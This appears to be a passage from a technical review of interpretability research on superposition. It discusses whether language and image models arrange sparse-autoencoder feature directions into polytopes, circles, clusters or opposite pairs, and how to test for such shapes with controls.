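Features arranged in a circle complicate the use of polytopes as a signature of superposition. Twelve evenly spaced directions in a plane point to the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon, which is a uniform polytope, and each direction has a dimensionality of 1/6. This polygon is regular because of circular correlations in the data, whereas a pentagon of independent features results from interference. To distinguish the two causes, researchers have to check whether neighbouring features occur together. This test is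 limited because circles also arise in networks trained on modular addition, where the inputs are not correlated.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

The names of the months have circular correlations in Wikipedia text as well. January, for example, appears more often with February and December than with August. Prieto and colleagues plotted the two main principal components of the 12 month directions in a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions, and the directions formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered the months with an average score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing each month's average. Prieto and colleagues classify the months as in linear superposition because none of the month directions were exactly perpendicular.

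The circle is probably only part of the arrangement. Two dimensions could give a score of 0.98 for 12 separate words only if nearly all the variation in those words lay in a plane. The months more likely have largely separate directions, with a smaller shared component that forms the circle. In a three-dimensional plot, the months also rise and fall around the circle. The high score shows that a linear decoder can recover the months, but not how much constructive interference contributes.

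When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network gives it a reading of about 0.2 instead of 1. Adding related words such as "December" brings the reading closer to 1. When a text lists all 12 months, their interference almost cancels, so the text does not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

"Beatles" depends even more on context. The network barely reconstructs the word when it appears alone, but scores above 0.5 on it across the validation data. In 81 percent of the validation texts that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improve its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU suppress false readings when related words appear without it, but can also make the network miss "Beatles" in an unusual context. The overall score is better evidence that the benefits outweigh the false readings, because the 81 percent covers only texts that contain the word.

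Prieto and colleagues also classified the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. They found 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably met the threshold with neither decoder. By this standard, about 89 percent of the words stored in superposition required non-linear decoding, even with realistic correlations.

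These counts don't measure how common constructive interference is. A frequent word whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the others also passes the linear test, and "Beatles" benefits from its context while still relying on the ReLU. The threshold is also low, equal to the best linear score for an opposite pair of independent on/off features, so small changes in the threshold or the data could change how such features are classified.

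### The effect of width and weight decay

With a 200-dimensional hidden layer, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or personal names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They mapped the directions onto a plane with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Two similar methods also showed clusters.

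Different groups of words lost their structure at different hidden-layer widths. As the layer grew, the directions for the months became almost perpendicular, while those for the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the months being more common and so getting more of the network's capacity. A single network can therefore contain perpendicular directions for some words and strongly overlapping directions for others.

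A network can arrange words by meaning without being able to recover them accurately. Words with recovery scores below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, but the network had not stored enough information to determine whether each one was present. If superposition requires more accurate recovery than this, these words are not in superposition.

### Are the polytopes deformed or replaced?

Elhage and colleagues treat the uniform polytopes as a starting point that real data would deform. The stretched pentagon and the opposite pairs that form among features of unequal importance both support this view. Many of their correlated features also formed familiar shapes, and the correlations determined which features went where. Even the 12 circular features formed opposite pairs once the network had enough dimensions.

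Prieto and colleagues instead attribute the polytopes to the special case of sparse, uncorrelated features. In their account, realistic correlations produce clusters and circles that stretching a polytope would not explain. The word network supports part of this. Related directions in a cluster have positive overlaps, whereas the small polytopes keep overlaps negative where possible. Some of this positive overlap improves the reconstruction, as "Christmas" and "Beatles" show.

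The word network is weaker evidence that correlations removed the polytopes. It has 10,000 features and hundreds of dimensions, and toy models of that size have widely spread overlaps even when all features are alike and independent. Prieto and colleagues do not compare it with a network trained on data in which each word is shuffled separately across the inputs, which would remove the correlations but keep the word frequencies. They also do not report searching for small polytopes among the 4,073 words in non-linear superposition, where opposite pairs would be most likely.

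Deformation therefore better describes small networks whose features are sparse and only moderately unequal or correlated. When strongly correlated features must share too few dimensions, the data can produce a different geometry. The 12-feature experiment shows both outcomes on the same data. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the toy models that a shape has to be interpreted together with the training objective and the feature statistics.

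A bag-of-words autoencoder is also much simpler than a language model. Its inputs ignore word order and repetition, and its features are words the researchers chose, whereas a language model computes its features from text. The autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so it never uses its features to compute anything else. Its encoder and decoder share weights, a constraint that many real networks don't have.

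Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with a different dataset, OpenWebText, and in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformer to report which words had already appeared in the text, not to predict the next word. Both tasks reward a network for remembering which words occur together, so the results do not show how much of this geometry would remain in a model trained for another task.

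## How to look for the shapes in a trained model

Researchers have to estimate a trained language model's feature directions before they can measure any angles, and errors in the estimates can hide a shape or create a false one. A test could run as follows:

1. Collect candidate feature directions.
2. Choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.
3. Scale every direction to length 1 and compute the overlap (the inner product) of every pair, keeping its sign.
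4. Link any two directions whose overlap is too large to be chance, and sort the linked directions into groups.
5. Compare the overlaps within each group with those of a candidate shape, such as −1/2 for all three pairs in a triangle.
6. Repeat the whole search on random directions, including random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations.

### Candidate directions

The feature directions usually come from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder determines which dictionary entries are active on an input, and the decoder adds up one direction for each active entry. The decoder directions are the ones to test, because a feature direction in the toy models is also the vector that a feature adds to the hidden layer.

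A researcher who already has a list of properties can use probes instead. A probe is a classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a text is in French. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared probes with autoencoders on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97 on a score that counts both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88.

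Linear probes can detect features accurately and still give the wrong angles between them. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, with an overlap of +0.5. To read one feature without interference, a probe needs a direction perpendicular to the other. The two probe directions are then 120 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.5, the same as for features arranged in an equilateral triangle. Using the average activation when a feature is present minus the average when it is absent avoids this problem, as long as the feature occurs independently of the others.

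The third source is the output embedding, the last matrix in a language model. It has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's row with the final activation vector. The rows are model weights, so researchers don't have to estimate them. But they cover only the model's last step. Like probe directions, they also show how the model reads an activation, which may differ from how it writes one.

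### The choice of inner product

The tied toy model computes $W^\top W$ to reconstruct its input, so its output depends directly on the ordinary inner products between the columns of $W$. In a language model, the predictions don't determine the angles between the output-embedding rows. If $\gamma_y$ is the row for token $y$ and $h$ is the final activation vector, the token's score is $h\cdot\gamma_y$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma_y$ with $A\gamma_y$ and every $h$ with $(A^{-1})^\top h$ leaves all the scores unchanged but can change the angles between the rows.

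Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, respond to this problem by looking for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They estimate it from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the output-embedding rows:

$$\langle u,v\rangle = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

Measuring with $\Sigma^{-1}$ affects tests for polytopes, because it is the same as multiplying every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then using the ordinary inner product. After that multiplication, the mean-subtracted rows of the output embedding form a tight frame and use all of their capacity, even if the embedding is random. Tightness and full capacity under this inner product are therefore not evidence of learned structure.

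An inner product chosen after the fact can also create the shapes. For any three directions in a plane that don't all fit into one half of it, such as directions at angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees to each other, some inner product makes them form an equilateral triangle. In 768 dimensions, a single inner product can do this for 384 planes at once and make the planes perpendicular to each other, if they are linearly independent. Researchers should therefore fix the inner product before looking for shapes, and a shape that appears only under an unusual inner product deserves suspicion.

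### A worked example

The figures below are calculated for a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the sizes used in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. They are not measurements of a model. They compare random directions with a hypothetical equiangular frame, and with random directions that include one planted equilateral triangle.

| Statistic | Random | Equiangular | Random with one triangle |
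|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0361 | 0.0352 | 0.0361 |
| Mean absolute overlap | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Largest absolute overlap | about 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with absolute overlap of 0.25 or more | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature dimensionality | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.044 at the triangle's corners |

No exactly equiangular frame of this size exists, so its column shows the values it would have if it reached the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap.

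The root-mean-square overlap isn't useful for distinguishing a random set of directions from an equiangular one. It is 0.0352 for every tight frame of this size, however irregular, so the small difference between the two sets only reflects how evenly their directions cover the space. The mean absolute overlap does distinguish them, because the overlaps in a random set vary in size while those in an equiangular set are all equal in size. Neither average would reveal triangles. Even if every direction in the dictionary belonged to a triangle in a randomly oriented plane, the root-mean-square overlap would rise only from 0.0361 to 0.0365.

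The largest overlap is more sensitive. Among 134 million random pairs, some overlaps are much larger than average, but the largest is about 0.21. The triangle's overlap of −0.5 is far outside that range. Comparing the largest overlap with the Welch bound of 0.035 shows whether the set could be nearly equiangular. The comparison reveals little else, because a single duplicated dictionary entry raises the largest overlap to 1.

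A histogram of the signed overlaps shows more than any of these single numbers. Random directions produce a narrow hump around zero, and small shapes add spikes outside it. Opposite pairs give a spike at −1, triangles at −0.5 and tetrahedra at −0.33. Pentagons give two, at −0.81 and +0.31. The spikes may contain very few pairs, so the count axis needs to be logarithmic. Even if all the directions formed triangles, only about one pair in 8,000 would have an overlap of −0.5.

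Larger simplices are harder to see because their overlaps are closer to zero. A simplex with six corners has overlaps of −0.2, and one or two random pairs would also fall below that. With seven corners, the overlaps are −0.17, and more than 200 random pairs would fall below that. A researcher could still find such a simplex from the pattern of all its overlaps, but not from any single pair.

Feature dimensionality, which gave clear lines in the 2022 experiments, is almost useless for a dictionary of this size. The dimensionalities can add up to at most 768, so their average can't exceed 0.047. A corner of the planted triangle overlaps slightly with more than 16,000 other directions. The squares of these overlaps add up to about 21, compared with 0.5 from the other two corners, so the corner's dimensionality is 0.044 instead of 2/3. To recover fractions like 2/3, a researcher has to find a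 small group of directions in some other way and then compute the measure within that group.

### Finding and matching groups

In a large dictionary, hardly any two directions are exactly perpendicular, so the rule that Elhage and colleagues used for their graphs would link nearly all of them, and the test needs a threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.25 produces almost no chance links and keeps each shape from the 2022 plot connected. Below about 0.14, each direction has more than one chance link on average, and most of the dictionary merges into a single group.

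Once the researcher has isolated a group of features, its Gram matrix can identify the shape. Ivanov and colleagues prove that no other shape has the two eigenspaces of a simplex. For other shapes, the eigenvalues aren't enough. The cube and the turned cube have the same eigenvalues, so the researcher has to compare the individual overlaps at each corner.

A match with a polytope shows only how the feature directions are arranged. Recovering the features' values needs a separate test, as Shi and colleagues stress, because overlapping directions can carry values that a linear decoder cannot reconstruct accurately. A researcher who finds a triangle therefore also has to show that some decoder, linear or not, can recover the values of its three features.

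### The spectral measure

Ivanov and colleagues propose a statistic that needs no threshold for individual pairs. It starts from the frame operator $F=WW^\top$, whose eigenspaces separate directions in which features are densely packed from directions in which they are not. Let $P_e$ be the projection onto eigenspace $e$. The share of feature $i$ that lies in that eigenspace is

$$p_{i,e}=\frac{\|P_eW_i\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

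Each feature's shares add up to 1. Its spectral measure is the list of eigenvalues with their shares. A feature is localised if one eigenvalue's share is close to 1. In the example, rock, paper and scissors each have their whole share at the eigenvalue 3/2, and heads and tails have theirs at 2.

Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane are the opposite case. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 1.5, along the line halfway between the vectors, and 0.5, perpendicular to it. Each vector has 75 percent of its squared length in the first eigenspace and 25 percent in the second, so neither is localised. The average eigenvalue, weighted by these percentages, is 1.25. Dividing the vector's squared length by this average gives the feature dimensionality, 0.8. The spectral measure therefore contains the feature dimensionality and also shows whether the feature is spread over several eigenspaces.

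This makes it good at detecting perpendicular blocks packed to different densities, such as a block of triangles next to a block of pairs. It can't separate two blocks with the same density, because they share an eigenvalue. It would also miss the planted triangle. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $F$ already range from about 13 to 32, and the triangle contributes only 1.5 in its own plane.

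Noise makes the eigenvalues of an estimated dictionary all slightly different, so every eigenspace is a single line. The researcher has to decide which eigenvalues to treat as equal, and a broad enough grouping will make every feature look localised.

Localisation implies that features in the same eigenspace should fall on a straight line in a plot of feature dimensionality against squared length, with a slope of one over the eigenvalue. Ivanov and colleagues used this as a check in toy models, fitting such lines across 3,200 training runs containing about 3.3 million features. The check is less useful for autoencoders because their decoder directions usually all have length 1, which reduces each line to a point.

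Ivanov and colleagues say that the spectral measure applies to any weight matrix, but they applied it only to toy models. They expect localisation in real models but describe it as "not yet directly measured". Their indirect evidence is that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution, and such distributions accompany localised states in disordered materials. But they also point out that two models with similar eigenvalues can differ in how their features are spread over the eigenspaces.

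### How many features small shapes can hold

If each small shape occupies its own perpendicular subspace, the number of dimensions limits how many shapes the test can find in a wide dictionary.

| Shape | Features per dimension | Most features in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4/3 | 1,024 |
| Triangle | 3/2 | 1,152 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1,536 |
| Pentagon | 5/2 | 1,920 |
| Square antiprism | 8/3 | 2,048 |

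The dictionary in the worked example has 16,384 directions, or about 21 per dimension. Even the antiprism has room for only an eighth of them, so we can conclude without measuring any angles that these shapes, in perpendicular subspaces, can't account for the whole dictionary.

The dictionary may still contain far fewer distinct features than entries, because some entries may never be active and others may be near-copies of the same feature. Unused entries alone are unlikely to explain the difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on 2,304-dimensional activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and only about 0.1 percent of the entries were unused. Antiprisms could hold 6,144 features in that space, so there would have to be an average of 12 entries per feature.

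Larger shapes can hold more features per dimension. The eight-dimensional uniform polytope $4_{21}$ has 240 corners and so holds 30, but it has a great deal of positive interference, since each corner has an overlap of +0.5 with 56 others. Regular polygons have no upper limit, but holding 21 features per dimension would require about 43 corners in a plane, with neighbours only 8 degrees apart.

The subspaces also don't have to be exactly perpendicular. The count does not rule out that the 16,384 directions form 5,461 triangles in slightly overlapping planes, with one direction left over. The histogram would show these triangles as over 16,000 pairs at a cosine of −0.5, where we would expect none by chance.

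Whoever trains the autoencoder also chooses the number of entries per dimension. Training a dictionary with 1,536 entries in 768 dimensions would give exactly two per dimension, enough for opposite pairs, without changing the language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model's dictionary always has fewer entries than the model has features. If so, the model has more features per dimension than the dictionary has entries, which leaves even less room for small perpendicular shapes in the model than in the dictionary.

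### Errors in the dictionary

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues showed this on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When the features had unequal frequencies, TopK found 43 percent and the others between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

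These rates matter more for shapes than for single features, because detecting a shape requires finding the feature at every corner. If an autoencoder finds each feature independently with a probability of 43 percent, it finds all three corners of a triangle 8 percent of the time and all eight corners of an antiprism about 0.1 percent of the time. The true rates could be higher for shapes whose corners are all common features, and would be lower for shapes made of rare ones.

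Even successful recovery distorts the angles. Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors point in unrelated directions. Every overlap then shrinks to about 64 percent of its true value. A triangle's −0.5 becomes −0.32, close to a tetrahedron's −0.33. A tetrahedron's −0.33 becomes −0.21, no larger than the largest chance overlap in the worked example. A test for exact values will miss such shapes, and loosening it will produce more false positives.

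Autoencoders can also split one feature into several entries or merge several features into one. Splitting adds extra corners next to a real one, so a triangle may appear to have four or five corners. Removing near-duplicate entries would fix this, but removing one entry from every pair that overlaps by more than 0.9 would also destroy any regular polygon with 14 or more corners. Merging can make a triangle look like an opposite pair. The three directions in an equilateral triangle add up to zero, so an entry that merges rock and paper points exactly away from scissors.

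Autoencoders are likely to merge features that occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that strengthening the correlations in their synthetic data improved reconstruction but made the entries slightly worse at detecting individual features, in line with earlier evidence that autoencoders mix correlated features into one entry. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the same researchers trained autoencoders on 50 features in 40 dimensions and found that allowing the wrong number of entries to be active at once produces wrong features. The overlaps between decoder directions were roughly smallest at the correct number. Choosing the number with the smallest overlaps would be risky in a search for polytopes, though, because it favours dictionaries with weaker negative overlaps. It's safer to report results for several settings.

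A false triangle can come from the decoder's bias, a constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions and exactly one of them is active, with the value 1, on every input. The autoencoder can use the average of the three directions as its bias and represent each input by its difference from that average. The three differences are 120 degrees apart, so the dictionary contains an equilateral triangle even though the model gives each feature its own dimension. A common training penalty, on the sum of the active entries' values, is lower for this solution because each input needs a value of only 0.82 instead of 1. One can check for this error by measuring how often none of the three features is active, which is usually the case in the sparse toy models but never happens in this example.

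### Dictionaries that are nearly random

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The chance that such a dictionary can come that close to any given feature direction is below $10^{-315}$. Yet it scored nearly as well as an ordinary one on several standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Nearly random dictionary |
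|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these measures therefore don't show that a dictionary is suitable for a test of its geometry. Ordinary training may have a similar problem. In one unconstrained autoencoder, most decoder directions had moved little from their random start after 5 percent of training, although the share of variance explained had already reached 0.80, against a final value of 0.86. Random-looking overlaps in a finished dictionary may be left over from its initialisation.

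The dictionary's own starting directions are thus a useful control, and saving them takes little effort. Even small movements from these directions can matter. For example, three perpendicular directions become an equilateral triangle if each turns by about 35 degrees, which would satisfy the constraint in this experiment. The comparison should therefore cover how far each direction moved and the angles between directions before and after training.

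### Random controls and repeated searches

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so uniformly random directions are too easy a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues initialised some of their dictionaries with a better control. They estimated the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, drew random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and rescaled them to length 1. These vectors lie mostly along the directions in which the activations vary most.

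If the 16,384 directions of the worked example were arranged randomly within only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the largest absolute overlap would be about 0.54, compared with 0.21 across all 768. Around seven pairs would fall below −0.5 by chance, so a single overlap of −0.5 would be weak evidence of a triangle. A complete triangle, with all three overlaps near −0.5, would still practically never occur by chance.

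A looser criterion brings back the risk of chance matches, because a dictionary of this size contains about 730 billion sets of three directions. If one random set in a billion passes, the search returns about 730 triangles by chance. There are around $10^{29}$ sets of eight. Searching by meaning, for example among entries for days, colours or chess pieces, reduces the number of sets but lets the researcher choose the lists and leave out members that don't fit. The remedy in both cases is to run the same search on the control dictionaries and compare the number of matches.

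Repeating the search on a second autoencoder, trained from a different random seed, guards against unstable entries. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to initialisation among autoencoders' documented weaknesses. A shape is stronger evidence if the same features form it both times, but it may still reflect the data or the method rather than anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders found features in transformers with random weights, so a search on an untrained copy of the model is worth adding to the controls.

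### Testing the test on known shapes

The direct way to test whether an autoencoder preserves polytopes is to plant some and look for them. In principle, an autoencoder should be able to preserve them. If features are rare and only one member of a triangle is active at a time, the activations in that plane lie along three rays, and a sparse dictionary reconstructs them best with one entry per ray. Existing benchmarks come close to this test but don't include it. SynthSAEBench has correlated and hierarchical features but no planted shapes, and its directions are random vectors that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso push slightly apart. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduces the opposite pair in a two-feature toy model but excludes shapes with three to eight features.

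*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) embeds 48 known curves and surfaces, including circles, spheres and tori, in synthetic activations and trains TopK autoencoders on sparse mixtures of them. The autoencoders captured the subspaces of these objects best within a limited range of sparsity settings. Outside this range, further analysis of the dictionary could still recover some of the structure. The result doesn't carry over directly to polytopes, because their corners are separate directions, which suit an autoencoder better than a continuous surface does. But it suggests trying several sparsity settings before concluding that a shape is absent.

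The scoring would also need to change. Benchmarks often ignore the sign of the cosine when they match dictionary entries to true features, as *SynthSAEBench* does. One entry then matches both features of an opposite pair perfectly. Requiring a different entry for each feature doesn't fix this, because two copies of the same entry would still get a perfect score. A test for polytopes has to use signed cosines and score the overlaps within each group as well as the individual directions.

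Planting shapes in a language model's real activations would be more informative than a fully synthetic test. A researcher could add artificial features, arranged as pairs, triangles and pentagons, to the recorded activations at realistic frequencies and then train the autoencoder as usual. The more of the planted shapes the search recovers, the more strongly a failure to find natural ones would suggest that they are absent.

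## How feature directions are spread in trained models

The easiest directions to measure in a language model are the rows of its output embedding, which researchers can read directly from the weights.

### Token directions in language models

Liu and colleagues measured these rows in four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), GPT-2 (four sizes) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). They scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared overlaps of all pairs. This average fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. They call the data quite noisy and did not fit a line to them, so they did not measure an exponent for this decline.

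The exponent they do report, 0.91 ± 0.04, describes how the models' loss falls with width. They evaluated the models on four text datasets and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{\alpha}}+L_0,$$

with one $C$ and one $\alpha$ for all models and a separate $L_0$ for each combination of family and dataset. Their theory connects the two results, because the part of the loss that comes from imperfect representation should be proportional to the squared overlaps. But the wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Shi and colleagues accept the fits as support for an empirical connection and consider its mechanism still to be established.

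A decline as $1/m$ is almost no evidence of how the directions are arranged. The table gives the mean squared overlap for 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model's output embedding.

| Arrangement | Approximate formula | Mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Equiangular, at the Welch bound | $1/m-1/n$ | 0.00128 |
| Random | $1/m$ | 0.00130 |
| Triangles in random planes | $1/m+1/(2n)$ | 0.00131 |
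| Opposite pairs on random lines | $1/m+1/n$ | 0.00132 |

The number of tokens $n$ is so much larger than $m$ that the first term dominates in every row. Even if every token had an exact opposite, the average would rise by only 1.5 percent, far too little to see in noisy data.

The spread of the absolute overlaps would be more informative, but Liu and colleagues compared it with the spread for random directions only in their toy models. Two opposite directions also have the same absolute overlap as two duplicates.

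Adding the same vector to every row also changes the mean squared overlap, but the predicted probabilities stay the same because all token scores shift by the same amount. If every row had a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction and the rows were otherwise random, the mean squared overlap in 768 dimensions would be about 0.009 instead of 0.0013. The procedure that Liu and colleagues describe does not subtract the average row first.

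They conclude that language models are in strong superposition because there are far more tokens than dimensions and no row of the output embedding has zero length. This treats tokens as features, which is a rough simplification. A token such as "Paris" combines many properties (a city, a capital, French, capitalised), each shared with many other tokens. If a row is a sum of several feature directions, the features could form perfect triangles while the rows looked irregular. So even a better statistic on the output embedding couldn't show whether the features form polytopes.

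### Clusters in sparse dictionaries

Autoencoder dictionaries come closer to isolating individual features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that related features cluster together instead of keeping their overlaps small, and that other work found ordered circles, but not local regular polytopes. This summary of reported findings doesn't show that polytopes are absent, because it isn't based on a search that would have detected them. Clusters don't rule them out either, since a large dictionary could contain both.

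Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared a large dictionary of directions from DINOv2 with maximally spread directions. DINOv2 is an image model trained without labels that divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector with 768 dimensions. The dictionary, learned by an autoencoder, had 32,000 entries, with eight active per patch on average, and explained more than 88 percent of the variance on ImageNet photographs. They compared the overlaps between its entries with those of random directions and of an approximate Grassmannian frame. A Grassmannian frame is a set of directions whose largest absolute overlap is as small as possible.

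Entries in the learned dictionary overlapped more unevenly than random directions, which in turn overlap more unevenly than a Grassmannian frame. Most pairs of entries overlapped only weakly, but more pairs had large overlaps than in either baseline. There were also many entries in some directions and few in others. Entries that mattered for the same task, such as estimating depth, were more alike than entries picked at random.

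This shows that the dictionary as a whole is not close to equiangular. It is weaker evidence about how DINOv2 arranges its features, because the random baseline did not have the same covariance as the model's activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may put more entries where the activations vary most, to reduce its reconstruction error. Their method also requires every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which ties the dictionary more closely to the activations' overall distribution.

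A cluster can also form when the dictionary splits one broad feature into several entries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one entry for base64 text, while a larger one had separate entries for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows very wide, the training objective keeps refining its entries until each ray of data has its own. The number of neighbours an entry has therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

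Dorrell's analysis is more encouraging for a search for polytopes. Dorrell derives a condition that every pair of entries in an optimal dictionary must meet, which relates the angle between the two entries to how each varies while the other is off. Sparse, independent features meet this condition at any angle, so the objective doesn't force them into a particular arrangement, and the dictionary could preserve a triangle they form in the model.

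### How often features are active

In the main 2022 experiments, all features were equally common and independent of each other, but the entries of trained dictionaries vary widely in how often they are active. In the DINOv2 dictionary, the average entry is active on one patch in 4,000, which follows from the settings Fel and colleagues chose. Three entries, however, are active throughout the dataset, and they indicate whether a patch lies towards the left, right or bottom of the image.

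Language models have such entries too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the most frequently active entries in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The most common was active on about 40 percent of tokens and responded more strongly later in the text, while the next was active on about 35 percent and responded more strongly earlier. Others responded to the first token (about 30 percent) and to repetition (about 20 percent).

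Liu and colleagues counted token frequencies in four datasets, using the tokenizers of their four model families. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the 10,000th most common token was about 10,000 times rarer than the most common one.

Uniform polytopes could still form despite such unequal frequencies, because only the features within each polytope need similar frequencies. The toy pentagon lost a corner when one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the 15,000 features between ranks 10,000 and 25,000 all lie within a factor of 2.5 of each other. A model would then have plenty of features of similar frequency from which to build small polytopes, if other properties of the data allowed it.

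Co-occurrence is harder to compare with the toy models. Across the DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between how strongly two entries are active together and how much their directions overlap, so co-occurrence accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in overlap. They point out that some positive correlation may be automatic. The sum of co-activation times overlap over all pairs, including each entry paired with itself, equals the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which cannot be negative.

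In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together usually took perpendicular directions. In the bag-of-words network, correlated words often had positive overlaps, and the weak positive correlation in DINOv2 is somewhat closer to this pattern. But that correlation is an average over about 500 million pairs, so a few thousand triangles or opposite pairs would barely change it.

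### Opposite pairs

Opposite pairs are the only shape from the 2022 experiments that several groups have found among dictionary entries. Fel and colleagues report a small but significant number of nearly opposite entries in DINOv2, including pairs for white and black shirts and for vertical and horizontal lines. Random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never form such pairs.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many more opposite pairs among the frequently active entries of language-model dictionaries. They mainly used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. For each entry, they looked for the partner that maximized the cosine between the encoder directions times the cosine between the decoder directions. A partner exactly opposite in both gives $(-1)\times(-1)=1$. An exact duplicate would also give 1, but they found none.

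Most entries active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held across layers, in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two types of autoencoder.

These pairs look like the ones in the toy models, but their features seem to be related differently. In the 2022 experiments, two unrelated features shared a line because both were rarely active. Sun and colleagues read each of their pairs as two entries that describe a single line. Fel and colleagues similarly interpret white and black shirts as the two ends of one axis.

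Dorrell explains why an autoencoder would use two entries for one line. Its entries cannot take negative values, so each can push the reconstruction in only one direction. Suppose the activations are spread evenly along a line from $-1$ to $1$. A single entry can reconstruct them only if the autoencoder's bias is at one end of the line, and the entry's average value is then 1. If the bias is in the middle and one entry points each way, the two values add up to 1/2 on average. A penalty on the sum of the values therefore favours the pair.

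If some positions are more likely than others, the bias is best placed at the median, so each entry is active on about half of the inputs, or somewhat less once the penalty removes small values. This fits the 10 to 50 percent rates that Sun and colleagues report for frequently active entries. Some of their autoencoders limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their sum, but a pair of entries still helps because both can stay off near the middle of the line.

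On this account, the autoencoder produces the pair, though the line itself can still be real. Sun and colleagues tested whether it is at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B by removing the subspace of the frequently active entries from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer frequently active entries than the original. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of other entries did not have this effect.

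Some of the lines also affect what the model writes. In one text, one end of a line in layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino, and the other end the search for a buyer. In another text, the same ends tracked healthcare and a press conference. Pushing the activations towards one end often shifted the model's continuation towards the matching topic in that text.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a less favourable explanation for the opposite pairs in GPT-2 small. Because the less active entry of each pair always seemed uninterpretable, it conjectures that training had failed to find a better solution and used that entry to cancel false activations of the other. Sun and colleagues found that longer training did not reduce the number of frequently active entries. This is evidence against a simple lack of training, but it doesn't rule out the cancelling explanation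 for individual pairs.

The same geometry for a pair such as white and black shirts may or may not count as superposition, depending on how one counts features. If "white shirt" and "black shirt" are two features, they share a dimension in superposition, and a ReLU decoder can recover both because they rarely occur in the same patch. If they are the positive and negative values of one feature, that feature has a dimension to itself and there is no superposition.

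The autoencoder's activations can't show whether two features with opposite directions are mutually exclusive or unrelated. When the features have values $a$ and $b$, the hidden vector contains only $a-b$, and the sparsest way to reconstruct it is to activate one entry. The two entries will therefore look mutually exclusive even if the features often occur together. Researchers would need labels for the inputs themselves to check whether the features are unrelated and sometimes coincide, as they do in the toy model.

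Sun and colleagues also computed the score for rare entries, which makes their measurements a rough search for the pairs that the toy models predict. The score rose strongly with how often an entry was active, so close opposites seem to be much less common among rare entries, though a few may still exist.

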